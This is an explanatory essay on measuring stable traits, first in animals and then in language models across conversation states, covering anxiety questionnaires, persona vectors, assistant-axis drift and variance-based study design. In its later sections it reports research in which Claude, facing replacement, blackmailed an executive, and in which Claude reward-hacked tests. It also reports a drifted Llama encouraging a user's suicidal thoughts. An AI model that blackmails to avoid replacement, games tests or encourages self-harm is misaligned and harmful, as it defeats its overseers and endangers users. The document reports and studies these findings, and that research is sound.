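|---|---:|---:|
| Moved naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| Carried to new burrows | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Forced to stay | 31.1% | Included in the individual's share |

For the crickets that stayed put, R was 0.31, nearly twice the individual's share in the other groups. About that much of an increase would be expected if the burrow's effect had been counted as the individual's, because the individual's 17.2% and the burrow's 10.3% add up to 27.5%. Being carried had no detectable effect on the crickets' average behaviour or on its variance, so handling probably didn't cause the difference.

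Juveniles don't change burrows on their own. Among those that the researchers moved, the individual accounted for 10% of the variance and the burrow for 6%. Repeating the test any number of times without moving them could not have separated the two effects.

Niemelä and Dingemanse reserve "true" repeatability for differences due to genes and to irreversible effects of the environment, such as those of a poor diet early in life. They use "pseudo-repeatability" for consistency that comes from always testing an animal in the same surroundings. By this definition, hunger caused by a poor territory produces pseudo-repeatability, because it would end if the animal moved. Hunger caused by an inherited fast metabolism contributes to true repeatability, although the two kinds of hunger may feel the same to the animal and have the same effect on its score.

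Moving animals can't completely isolate true repeatability. A cricket with a long infection carries it to the new burrow, and the infection's effect on behaviour still counts towards the individual's share. The experiment removes the influence of one particular place, a considerable improvement on testing every cricket at home, but the remaining 17% or 18% may include other reversible states.

### Wilson's patchy habitat

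In a note on how biologists interpret R, Wilson discusses Niemelä and Dingemanse's definition and accepts that a researcher may want to exclude the effects of an animal's surroundings. But he objects to calling an estimate biased because it includes them. The crickets that stayed at one burrow did differ consistently.

Wilson's example is a population in which a trait depends on food and the animals rarely leave their own patch of habitat, so differences between rich and poor patches add to the lasting differences between individuals. An analysis that removes the effect of the patch could be seen as correcting an R that was too high, or as making R too low by removing differences that matter in the real population. It could also be seen as answering a different question, which is how consistently the animals would differ if they all lived in the same conditions. Wilson leans towards this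 last view, but accepts researchers calling R biased in either direction if they explain what they mean.

The case for keeping the patch effect is strongest when animals compete for territories. If aggressive birds win the best patches, and aggression is partly inherited, the difference between patches partly results from temperament. Correcting for the patch would then remove some of the differences the researcher wanted to measure.

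Wilson is right about the statistics, and his approach works well for anyone with a definite use for the score. A warden who wants to know which crickets will flee early from their present burrows should use the figure of 0.31. A breeder who plans to move the crickets to identical cages should use the lower figure. But Niemelä and Dingemanse have a good point about design. If every animal has always stayed in its own patch, the breeder's figure can't be estimated from the data, even when the purpose is clear. The researcher needs either some animals that move or several animals in each patch. With several per patch, the researcher can estimate the differences that remain among neighbours, but can't tell whether the patch attracted a certain kind of animal.

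Wilson also warns against inferring a cause from a high R, even after adjustment, since "correlations cannot prove causation just because they are intra‐class correlations". Adjustment removes only the influences that someone measured, so any others that stay constant for an animal still contribute to R.

### Birth date and metabolism in wild rats

Sometimes an internal state and a behaviour are correlated because something else affects both. Qiu, Schradin and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal*, studied 75 wild female bush Karoo rats, solitary rodents of about 100 g from a semi-arid part of South Africa. They caught each rat in the morning, recorded whether it entered an open field within ten minutes, and filmed it there for five minutes. After two or three hours of rest, they measured its oxygen consumption. They tested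 each rat up to four times, for a total of 148 sessions.

Rats with higher resting metabolic rates travelled farther (standardised coefficient 0.17) and spent more time exploring (0.23). This seems to support the idea that a fast metabolism makes an animal more active.

The researchers then used path analysis, a method that estimates several possible causal links together. They included each rat's date of birth, age group and body mass, the year, the temperature and the amount of food nearby. Rats born later in the breeding season were more likely to enter the arena, explored more, travelled farther and had higher metabolic rates. Once the researchers accounted for date of birth, they found no significant direct link between metabolism and behaviour. The amount of food nearby had no significant effect on either.

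Qiu and colleagues conclude that date of birth drives the association, but judging by their coefficients, it may be only part of the explanation. If birth date were the sole shared cause, the expected association would be roughly the product of its effects on behaviour and on metabolism. For exploration that is 0.365 × 0.240, or about 0.09, compared with the 0.23 they found. For distance it is 0.267 × 0.240, or about 0.06, compared with 0.17. The rest could come from other variables in the model, such as the year, or from a direct link too weak to detect with 75 rats.

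The researchers estimated each rat's date of birth from its weight at first capture, so a rat that grew slowly would seem to have been born later than it was. The results held when they used two-week or four-week intervals instead of exact dates. That makes small errors less of a concern, but wouldn't remove a consistent bias towards late dates for slow growers.

Even if birth date explains everything, the late-born rats may still have a different temperament. They grow up when the population is denser and fewer of the stick lodges they shelter in are free. Qiu and colleagues think this favours bold, active animals. Niemelä and Dingemanse would count the result as true repeatability if crowding early in life changes a rat permanently, but not if the rat is bold only because it still needs a lodge. Giving some late-born rats plenty of free lodges and testing them again would help distinguish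 these possibilities.

### Inbred and outbred crickets

Researchers can also look for the source of lasting differences by comparing genetically varied animals with almost genetically identical ones. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) makes this comparison in banded crickets. The five inbred lines came from 23 generations of sibling mating, followed by about 50 generations of mating within each line. The outbred line came from crickets collected in California in 2014. All the lines lived in the same room on the same diet.

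The researchers tested 238 crickets up to three times each, and recorded how far each one walked in an open field in 220 seconds. R was 0.41 in the outbred crickets and 0.15 in the inbred ones. The variances, in units of 10,000 square centimetres, show where the difference comes from:

| | Outbred | Inbred |
|---|---:|---:|
| Among-individual variance | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| Within-individual variance | 3.4 | 4.6 |
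| R | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The inbred crickets differed less from each other and were also less consistent. Both lowered their R, but the smaller differences lowered it more. Even if the inbred crickets had been as consistent as the outbred ones, their R would have been only 0.81/(0.81 + 3.4), or about 0.19.

This is fairly good evidence that genes contribute to lasting differences in exploration, but there was only one outbred line, and the researchers had collected the data for other purposes. Two of the inbred lines also still had about half the among-individual variance of the outbred crickets. Sweep and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that outside crickets got into those lines. Animals can evidently differ consistently without differing genetically. Sweep and colleagues cite Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning, in which other researchers found an R of 0.3 to 0.35 for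 activity despite nearly identical rearing conditions.

The result doesn't separate temperament from state, either. Genes could make a cricket more active by giving it a faster metabolism and a bigger appetite, so some of the difference between 0.41 and 0.15 could come from inherited differences in hunger.

### When a passing state counts as permanent

Sweep and colleagues divide the among-individual variance in the standard way, into a genetic part and a "permanent environmental" part. "Permanent" here means only that an influence lasts at least as long as the measurements do, so, as they point out, it can include states that are otherwise temporary. A month-long infection counts as permanent in a two-week study but as temporary in a year-long one.

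The Karoo rats may provide an example. The peak rise in their metabolic rate after a loud alarm had an R of 0.37 when the tests were about two weeks apart in young adults, but only 0.10 over all four tests, which spanned about fourteen weeks. The R for resting metabolic rate was nearly the same over both periods, at 0.40 over the short one and 0.39 over the long one. The intervals around these figures are wide, and the rats grew older between tests. But a researcher who stopped after two weeks would have had little reason to think one measure was more lasting than the other.

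A slow change that affects every animal can also look like a difference between individuals if the researcher tests them at different times. Suppose all the birds in a wood become bolder from autumn to spring. A bird tested only in March will seem to have a bolder temperament than one tested only in October. Réale, Allegue and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding misleading estimates of among-individual variance caused by non-random sampling of individuals*, recommend testing all the animals in the same period and reporting how much their test dates differed. When that isn't possible, they suggest repeating the analysis without the animals that have the most extreme dates. If R falls sharply, much of the apparent difference in temperament may have come from the season.

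## What acts as a momentary state in a language model conversation

In one experiment, a 300-word story about a traumatic event more than doubled GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire written for people. Like lifting a mouse by the tail before a maze test, the story changed the measurement that followed. A language model has no stress hormones, so the story affected its answers only by being part of the text the model was processing.

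### What changes between one reply and the next

A language model calculates, from the text it is given, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The calculation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. These normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a model that sounds gloomier after an hour of sad messages still has the same weights.

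A language model's input grows with every turn of a conversation. At first it contains the user's message and usually some instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. By the tenth turn it also contains nine earlier messages and nine replies. Some chatbots also store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. The conversation state is everything in the current input that can change the next reply, including the company's instructions, earlier turns and stored notes.

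Instructions alone can have a large effect on a model's messages. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people exchanged messages with GPT-4 under two sets of instructions, only one of which told it to act anxious. The anxious version sent many more negative messages and far fewer positive ones (standardised differences of 1.6 and 2.9).

Replies can also vary when the input stays the same, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model rates the statement "I am tense" from 1 to 4. After a neutral text, it answers 1 in 80% of runs and 2 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. After a distressing text, it answers 3 in 70% of runs and 4 in the rest, for an average of 3.3. The difference of 2.1 between the averages is the effect of the conversation state, while the variation between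 runs with the same text is sampling noise.

This noise can be large. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* had three chatbots score the same patient transcripts twice. Each chatbot's two sets of scores differed by more than two points, out of a possible four, on at least one question in 40% of cases for ChatGPT, 80% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. Some time passed between the runs, so changes to the chatbots could also have contributed.

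Researchers can remove most of the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token. But this can make a small state effect look large. If a model gives the answer 2 a probability of 51% and the answer 3 a probability of 49%, it will always answer 2, and a slight change in the earlier text can make it always answer 3.

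### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

The comparison with animals holds in one important respect: a recent event can shift the next score. Most of the other similarities are weaker.

A model has no hunger or body clock, and the passage of time doesn't change it. A mouse calms down if left alone for long enough. But if a user leaves an upsetting conversation and returns a month later, the same model will process the same text, unless the company has changed the model or the software has added something to the input, such as the date. Only adding or removing text can change the conversation state, so a settling period for a model would consist of further turns or a new conversation.

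Experimenters can also copy a transcript and continue it in different ways from the same point, for example by adding a distressing message to one copy and a neutral message to another. Neither test affects the other. Nobody can test one mouse both hungry and fed at the same moment. Experimenters can also repeat the same test a thousand times without the model getting used to it.

Nothing carries over to a new conversation unless it is stored. Experimenters can therefore easily give a model a fresh start, but a chatbot's memory feature can undo this without their noticing. If the chatbot stores a note about yesterday's questionnaire, today's test is no longer independent of that questionnaire.

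### Questionnaires after distressing text

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. They first checked whether each model answered consistently when they reworded the items or reordered the answer options. Six models passed, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

They then placed a short text before each item, either a model-written account of feeling anxious about something (the anxious condition) or a description of a fact (the neutral condition). All six models scored higher after anxious text than after neutral text. Four also scored higher after anxious text than with no text, while GPT-3 and Falcon, whose scores were already high, did not clearly change.

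The questionnaire was the trait version, which asks how a person generally feels, yet about 100 words of text could change the score. Asking how someone usually feels doesn't guarantee an answer about a lasting trait, at least for a language model.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a change in behaviour. They used questions with too little information for a definite answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book a taxi. They counted an answer as biased if the model chose either person instead of saying that the information was insufficient.

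Texts associated with higher anxiety scores produced somewhat more biased answers (p = 0.02). But with the anxiety score held constant, the odds of a biased answer were about 2.0 times as high after neutral text as after no text, and about 1.9 times as high after anxious text. Much of the increase therefore came from having any text before the question. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not show the link between anxiety score and bias, possibly because their training data included the test questions, which OpenAI has confirmed for GPT-4.

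In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave a November 2023 version of GPT-4, set to temperature zero, a questionnaire about current feelings that is scored from 20 to 80. Without any added text, it averaged 30.8 over five runs, which counts as no or low anxiety in people. The runs varied because the researchers shuffled the answer options. After traumatic stories of about 300 words, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety.

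In a third condition, a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the story. The researchers used five stories and five exercises in every combination:

| Story | Score after the story | Average score after the story and an exercise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traffic accident | 61.6 | 40.2 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 |
| Military | 77.2 | 61.6 |

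The last column is calculated from the individual scores, which average 45.3 overall. Ben-Zion and colleagues give 44.4, because a few of their published averages don't match the scores in the same table. Either way, the exercises removed about three-fifths of the rise. After the military story, they removed only about a third.

The researchers also ran two controls with neutral text. In the first, a passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories, so the length of the text doesn't explain the effect. In the second, an excerpt from a vacuum cleaner manual replaced the relaxation exercise and had little effect on the score. The story's influence evidently lasted through about 300 words of unrelated text, but this control doesn't show what would happen after ten ordinary exchanges. The University of Zurich acknowledged in its announcement of the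 study that the dynamics in longer conversations are not yet known.

### Reasons to doubt that the answers describe a state

GPT-4 may simply have been continuing the story. The traumatic texts were in the first person and were followed by items such as "I am tense". A model that predicts likely text would tend to agree, since the narrator would be tense. The relaxation exercises would similarly lower the score because a story that ends in calm breathing makes a calm answer more likely.

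Even when told to answer according to its "current state", GPT-4 may be reporting the narrator's feelings. A better test would tell the same story in the third person, or ask separately about the narrator's feelings and the model's own. If GPT-4 scored 67.8 after a first-person story and close to 31 after a newspaper report of the same events, the high score would mostly reflect the narrator's feelings.

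Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only questionnaire answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the stories changed anything else GPT-4 did. They call "state anxiety" a metaphor for these answers. That seems right, because a model trained on human writing can answer as an anxious person would whether or not it feels anything. So the scores are not evidence that GPT-4 suffered during the story or felt better after the exercise.

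A change in behaviour can also come from what the user says, rather than from an internal mood. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested newer models with questions about a brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. Some simulated patients feared that it would burst, and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened by expressing empathy in 85% of replies to the first group and 40% of replies to the second. Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often for the first group (28%) than for the second (48%).

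These shifts are real changes in what the models write, but the models may just be adapting their replies to the patient. Because the shifts go in opposite directions, a correction worked out for one model could make another's scores less accurate. Biologists would say the models' reaction norms have different slopes.

### Measuring a persona inside the model

Researchers can avoid relying on self-description by measuring the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues introduced a way of finding a pattern of activations that corresponds to a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares two groups of replies, one that expresses the trait and one that does not:

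**persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it**

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 3 and 1 in anxious replies and 1 and 1 in calm ones. The vector would be (2, 0). To score a new reply, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and adds the results. A reply with activations of 2.5 and 4 scores 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 5, while one with activations of 1 and 4 scores 2. This score is called a projection, and a high one means the reply's activations resemble those of the anxious replies. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, or stage of the calculation.

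Researchers can also steer the model by adding some of the vector to its activations while it writes. If its behaviour then changes, the vector is more than a by-product of the behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) sets out three separate measurements: another model's rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait, the projection, and the model's choice in a game, such as how many dollars it shares. Measuring these separately is useful because a model could write generously and still keep the money.

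### Drift away from the usual assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a related method to measure how far a model moves from its usual helpful character during a conversation. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as themselves and in 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. The axis runs from the average activations for the other roles to the average for the default assistant.

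The researchers then had another AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They moved steadily away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This pattern appeared in all three tested models, and with each of the three models that played the user.

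The drift seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But emotional conversations also produce emotional messages, so the latest message partly reflects the earlier ones. To separate the two effects, a researcher could end a coding conversation and an emotional one with the same message and compare the replies.

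Ordinary requests can also return a model to its usual state. In one conversation, researchers instructed Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. After several requests for explanations and practical guidance, its activations returned to the usual range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs, although the original instruction was still in the transcript. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that an instruction's effect can fade within a few turns.

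Assigned personas can also fade in this way. Lu and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues in which models given a persona in their opening instructions followed it much less closely after a few turns. Li and colleagues attribute this to "attention decay", meaning that the model gives less weight to its opening instructions as the conversation grows. A model with an assigned persona may therefore score differently at turn 12 than at turn 2, even if nobody says anything upsetting in between.

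The drift that Lu and colleagues measured is related to behaviour as well as style. They began 2,750 conversations by asking a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

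The role instruction could produce a correlation like this by changing both the activations and the later replies. To test whether the activations affect the replies, the researchers kept them from moving too far from the assistant's usual range. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with little effect on four tests of ability. The researchers also took a conversation in which Llama had ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts and replayed the user's messages with the activations restricted. This time Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

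These results suggest that drift is more than a change of tone, but they come from fairly small models without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. The users were also simulated, and real people might change the subject sooner or push a model further over a longer conversation.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something closer to a mood in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, and used its activations to calculate a vector for each emotion. They then checked where these vectors were active in other text.

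The vectors responded to meaning as well as emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg. In another test, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The "happy" vector was more active in the "really good" version, even just before the model's reply. Earlier text therefore changed how the model processed identical later text, although the gap was only a couple of sentences.

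Claude also did more than copy the user's tone. In a conversation with a frantically excited user, the "calm" vector was inactive during the user's message but active during Claude's measured reply. Across eight test prompts, the vectors' activity during a reply correlated more strongly with their activity just before the reply (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

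Sofroniew and colleagues did not find an emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation. The emotion vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise a character's underlying emotion even when the character was talking about something else. It did well on conversations like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned accidental features of that data.

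A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods can't detect. The model could also recompute the relevant emotion from the transcript when needed, through attention, the mechanism that lets it use information from earlier tokens. In a stressed mouse, by contrast, corticosterone remains in the blood whether or not anything reminds the mouse of what happened.

### When the shift appears only in behaviour

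The strongest evidence that emotion vectors affect behaviour comes from steering. In one test, Claude played a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often it used the affair to blackmail the executive. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

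In another test, Claude had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could admit that it had failed or use a trick that passed the tests but would give wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this kind of trick reward hacking.

| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
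| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

In the published example of reward hacking with extra "desperate", Claude's text showed no clear sign of emotion. A researcher who read the transcript or gave Claude a questionnaire might have noticed nothing unusual. Ben-Zion and colleagues found a change in self-description but did not measure behaviour. In the reward hacking example, behaviour changed without a visible change in self-description, so researchers can't safely use either measurement in place of the other.

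Steering is artificial, however, and an ordinary conversation might not activate a vector as strongly. The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker. Among six versions of the blackmail scenario, those that produced more blackmail also tended to produce more "desperate" activity, but the versions could have differed in other ways that affected both. In a coding session, this activity rose as Claude's attempts failed and fell after it used a trick to pass the tests. This resembles how an animal reacts when a stressful event starts and then ends, but it is a single example.

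The closest thing to hunger in these experiments is a token budget, which limits how much text the model can use. During one long coding task, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens. These vectors changed as Claude wrote about the budget, whereas an animal's energy reserves fall whether or not it notices.

Steering Claude towards "calm" reduced blackmail and reward hacking, but it also made Claude more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, so calmer isn't always better. Steering towards either "sad" or "happy" also reduced blackmail. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest adding relaxation texts to conversations to make models safer, but a lower anxiety score wouldn't show whether a model had become more reliable or just more agreeable.

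### Is it a state?

There is a fairly strong case for treating the conversation state as a momentary state when measuring a model's traits. It changes from one test to the next, affects the score, and can affect behaviour unrelated to the earlier text. A researcher who ignores it will make the same mistake as one who compares a hungry mouse with a fed one without accounting for hunger. Experiments that steer or restrict the model's activations also show that the text affects behaviour through measurable processes inside the model.

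The main objection is that a state such as hunger normally belongs to the individual, while a transcript is outside the model. Anyone can edit the upsetting story or give it to a different model. On this view, the conversation is more like an animal's surroundings, and the model responds to it. The failure to find a persistent emotional state in Claude supports this view. The Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, also calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

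The objection is a good reason not to call the effect a mood, but it makes little difference to the measurement. Biologists already treat hunger and surroundings similarly when they analyse scores, because both can change a score without changing the trait. Besides, the activations the text produces are inside the model, even if they have to be recalculated from the transcript.

A researcher could test how far the effect depends on the original text by giving a model a distressing story, continuing with ten ordinary exchanges, and then making two copies of the transcript, one with the story removed. If the two copies behave differently in the next test, the story is still having a direct effect. If both differ from a conversation that never contained the story, its influence has also passed into the model's later replies, and deleting the story would not fully remove that influence.

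## How to measure a language model's trait across conversation states

A language model can score almost the same on a personality questionnaire in every new chat, but differently once the chat includes a setting. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), scores barely varied over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the researchers added a location or an event to the context. In several locations, conscientiousness fell three to five times as far in AutoGen, a system that runs language models as agents, as in CAMEL, a similar system.

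Repeating a test in a new chat measures little more than sampling noise, so to measure a trait, a researcher has to test each model in many different conversations. The simplest way is a model-by-conversation design, in which every model continues the same set of transcripts several times. This is like testing the same animals both fed and hungry, but with many more states to choose from.

### Naming the trait and the range of conversations

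Since time alone doesn't change a model, the researcher specifies the exact model version and a range of conversations instead of a period of time. A claim such as "This version warns users about risky plans more often than other models do, in advice conversations of up to 20 turns" is specific enough to test, unlike "This model is cautious."

The range of conversations sampled affects how stable the trait looks. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) compared the values that models expressed after conversations on different topics, such as chess, grammar and jokes. When they extended the comparison to 14 topics for two models, scores agreed less after conversations with longer opening messages. A researcher who samples only short, simple openings will probably overestimate stability.

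### Choosing the transcripts

The transcripts should reflect how people use the models within the named range. With ten upsetting stories, the researcher would learn only how models respond to upsetting stories. If 40% of the conversations are about coding, 30% about writing, 20% about practical advice and 10% about emotional problems, a set of ten would contain four, three, two and one of each. Drawing them at random within each category stops the researcher from picking the ones that give striking results. The transcripts should also vary in length and include any company instructions or stored notes that the model would normally receive.

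Every model should continue the same transcripts, because otherwise a difference between models could come from their conversations. Kovač and colleagues had each model talk to a second copy of itself, which played the user, so one model's conversation about jokes might have been more cheerful than another's, which could have affected the values it expressed afterwards.

There is a reasonable argument for their method, though, because a model's tendency to make conversations gloomy is part of its behaviour, and a shared transcript hides it. A shared transcript also contains replies that the tested model didn't write. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a behaviour that has appeared once in a conversation tends to persist in later turns, so the tested model may continue a pattern from another model's replies.

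One compromise is to give every model the same user messages and let it write its own replies, although some later messages may then fit the conversation badly. Trying both versions on a few transcripts would show whether the choice changes the ranking, and if it doesn't, shared transcripts are simpler.

### Repeating the sampling

The researcher then generates several replies from identical copies of each transcript. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) had several models reply 100 times to the same messages, with and without the earlier chat. Replies from the same model averaged between 0.72 and 0.80 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and replies from different models averaged between 0.44 and 0.60. The models could be told apart with or without the earlier chat, but replies can be similar in meaning without showing the same temperament.

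Asking the same question five times in one chat is a poor way to measure a trait across conversation states, because the model can see its earlier answers. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found that conversation history made seven models' answers more consistent. Some of this consistency may come from models matching what they have already written, which is closer to autocorrelation than to a trait.

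The order and wording of the questions should also vary between samples. If every sample uses the same version, a model's reaction to that version will look like part of its trait.

### Adding behavioural tasks

Self-report questionnaires can miss a change in a model's behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with a strong, moderate or weak form of a trait. Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports of the trait for characters with the strong form rose by only 0.2 points, while observers' ratings of it fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the instructions described the character.

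Kovač and colleagues added three tasks to their values questionnaire. Models playing fictional characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and whether to return a lost bag. Models playing real people decided how much time to spend on religious practice. Even in the most stable models, the correlation between benevolence score and donations was below 0.3.

Choosing tasks is hard because the same trait can lead to different acts. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of agreeableness, which might appear as reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as an expression of the trait in each task.

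If another language model scores the replies, it adds its own variance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes an analysis that treats the rating model, the prompt template and the answer format as separate sources of variance. A study of temperament could do the same by having at least two models rate every reply.

### Splitting the variance

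With the scores in hand, the researcher fits a model with four variable parts:

**score = overall mean + model effect + conversation effect + interaction + sampling error**

The model effect is the trait, measured as how far one model's average over the whole range of conversations lies from the average of all models. The conversation effect is a shift that all the models share, for example if they all sound more anxious after a sad story. The interaction is the part of a model's response to a particular conversation that other models don't share, and it is large when the models' reaction norms cross. Sampling error is the variation between a model's replies to the same transcript.

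Suppose the variances are 0.2 for model, 0.3 for conversation, 0.3 for interaction and 0.2 for sampling error. If each model gives S samples from each of C conversations, then

**reliability for ranking = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / C + sampling variance / (C × S))**

The reliability calculation excludes the conversation variance because a shared transcript shifts every model equally. With 50 samples from one conversation, the reliability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.004), or about 0.40. With five samples from each of ten conversations, also 50 in total, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.03 + 0.004), or about 0.85. If the effects are normally distributed, the first design ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 72% of the time and the second about 88%.

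Some users care about a model's level rather than its rank, for instance because a company won't deploy a model that scores above a fixed limit. The conversation effect then matters too, so the analyst adds the conversation variance divided by C to the denominator:

| Conversations × samples from each | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for level |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 × 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 × 50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
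| 5 × 10 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 × 5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 50 × 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The last column also gives the ranking reliability when each model has its own random conversations instead of shared ones. With ten conversations, using the same transcripts for every model raises this reliability from 0.76 to 0.85 without requiring more measurements.

Fifty conversations with one sample each give the best ranking, but the researcher can't separate the interaction from sampling error. Two samples from each of 25 conversations let the researcher separate the two and still give a reliability of about 0.93.

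Always testing in an empty chat produces pseudo-repeatability, because an empty chat is itself a conversation state. With the same variances, two samples from one conversation share both the model effect and the interaction, so across models they correlate at (0.2 + 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2), or about 0.71. Two samples from different conversations share only the model effect and correlate at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If a laboratory averages 50 samples from one conversation and then repeats this with the same conversation, the two sets of averages will correlate at 0.99, although their reliability as measures of the trait is 0.40.

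### Estimating the variances from data

The usual method starts from mean squares, which describe how much the averages for models, conversations and their combinations vary, in units that depend on the design. With eight models, ten conversations and five samples from each, the variances above would give these expected mean squares:

- sampling error: 0.2
- interaction: 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7
- model: 1.7 + 10 × 5 × 0.2 = 11.7
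- conversation: 1.7 + 8 × 5 × 0.3 = 13.7

The researcher estimates each variance from the observed mean squares. The interaction variance is (1.7 − 0.2)/5 = 0.3, the model variance is (11.7 − 1.7)/50 = 0.2, and the conversation variance is (13.7 − 1.7)/40 = 0.3. With real data, chance can make an estimate negative, and researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero.

Eight models are too few to estimate the model variance well. Even if the observed mean squares matched these values exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the model variance would run from about 0.07 to 0.94. More transcripts would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of models. This makes the reliability uncertain too, so researchers should report an interval for it, as *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does for both ranking and level.

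A pilot study can guide the design of the main one. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses estimated variances to predict whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. The same calculation can show whether a temperament study would benefit more from extra transcripts or extra samples.

### How stable the scores have been

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models, all from early 2024 or before, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They had each model play a set of characters and checked whether the characters kept the same ranking on each personal value after conversations on different topics. The highest correlations between rankings were 0.43 for fictional characters and 0.50 for real people. For the most stable model, the correlation for fictional characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15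 after 43. These figures measure how consistently one model's characters keep their ranking, not whether different models keep their ranking relative to each other.

Models were more consistent when they weren't assigned characters. Kovač and colleagues checked whether each model ranked its ten values in the same order after different conversations, and the highest correlation was 0.84. For the models they tested more extensively, the correlation didn't fall as conversations grew longer. But a model can keep the same order of values while all its scores rise or fall, so this measure can't replace the model effect.

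Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave more than 20 models two personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The models mostly ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain much of this variation. The order mattered because each model's context included the earlier questions and its own answers, which makes this an effect of conversation state.

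Seeing those earlier answers made the four largest models in that comparison more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more variable in most cases. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

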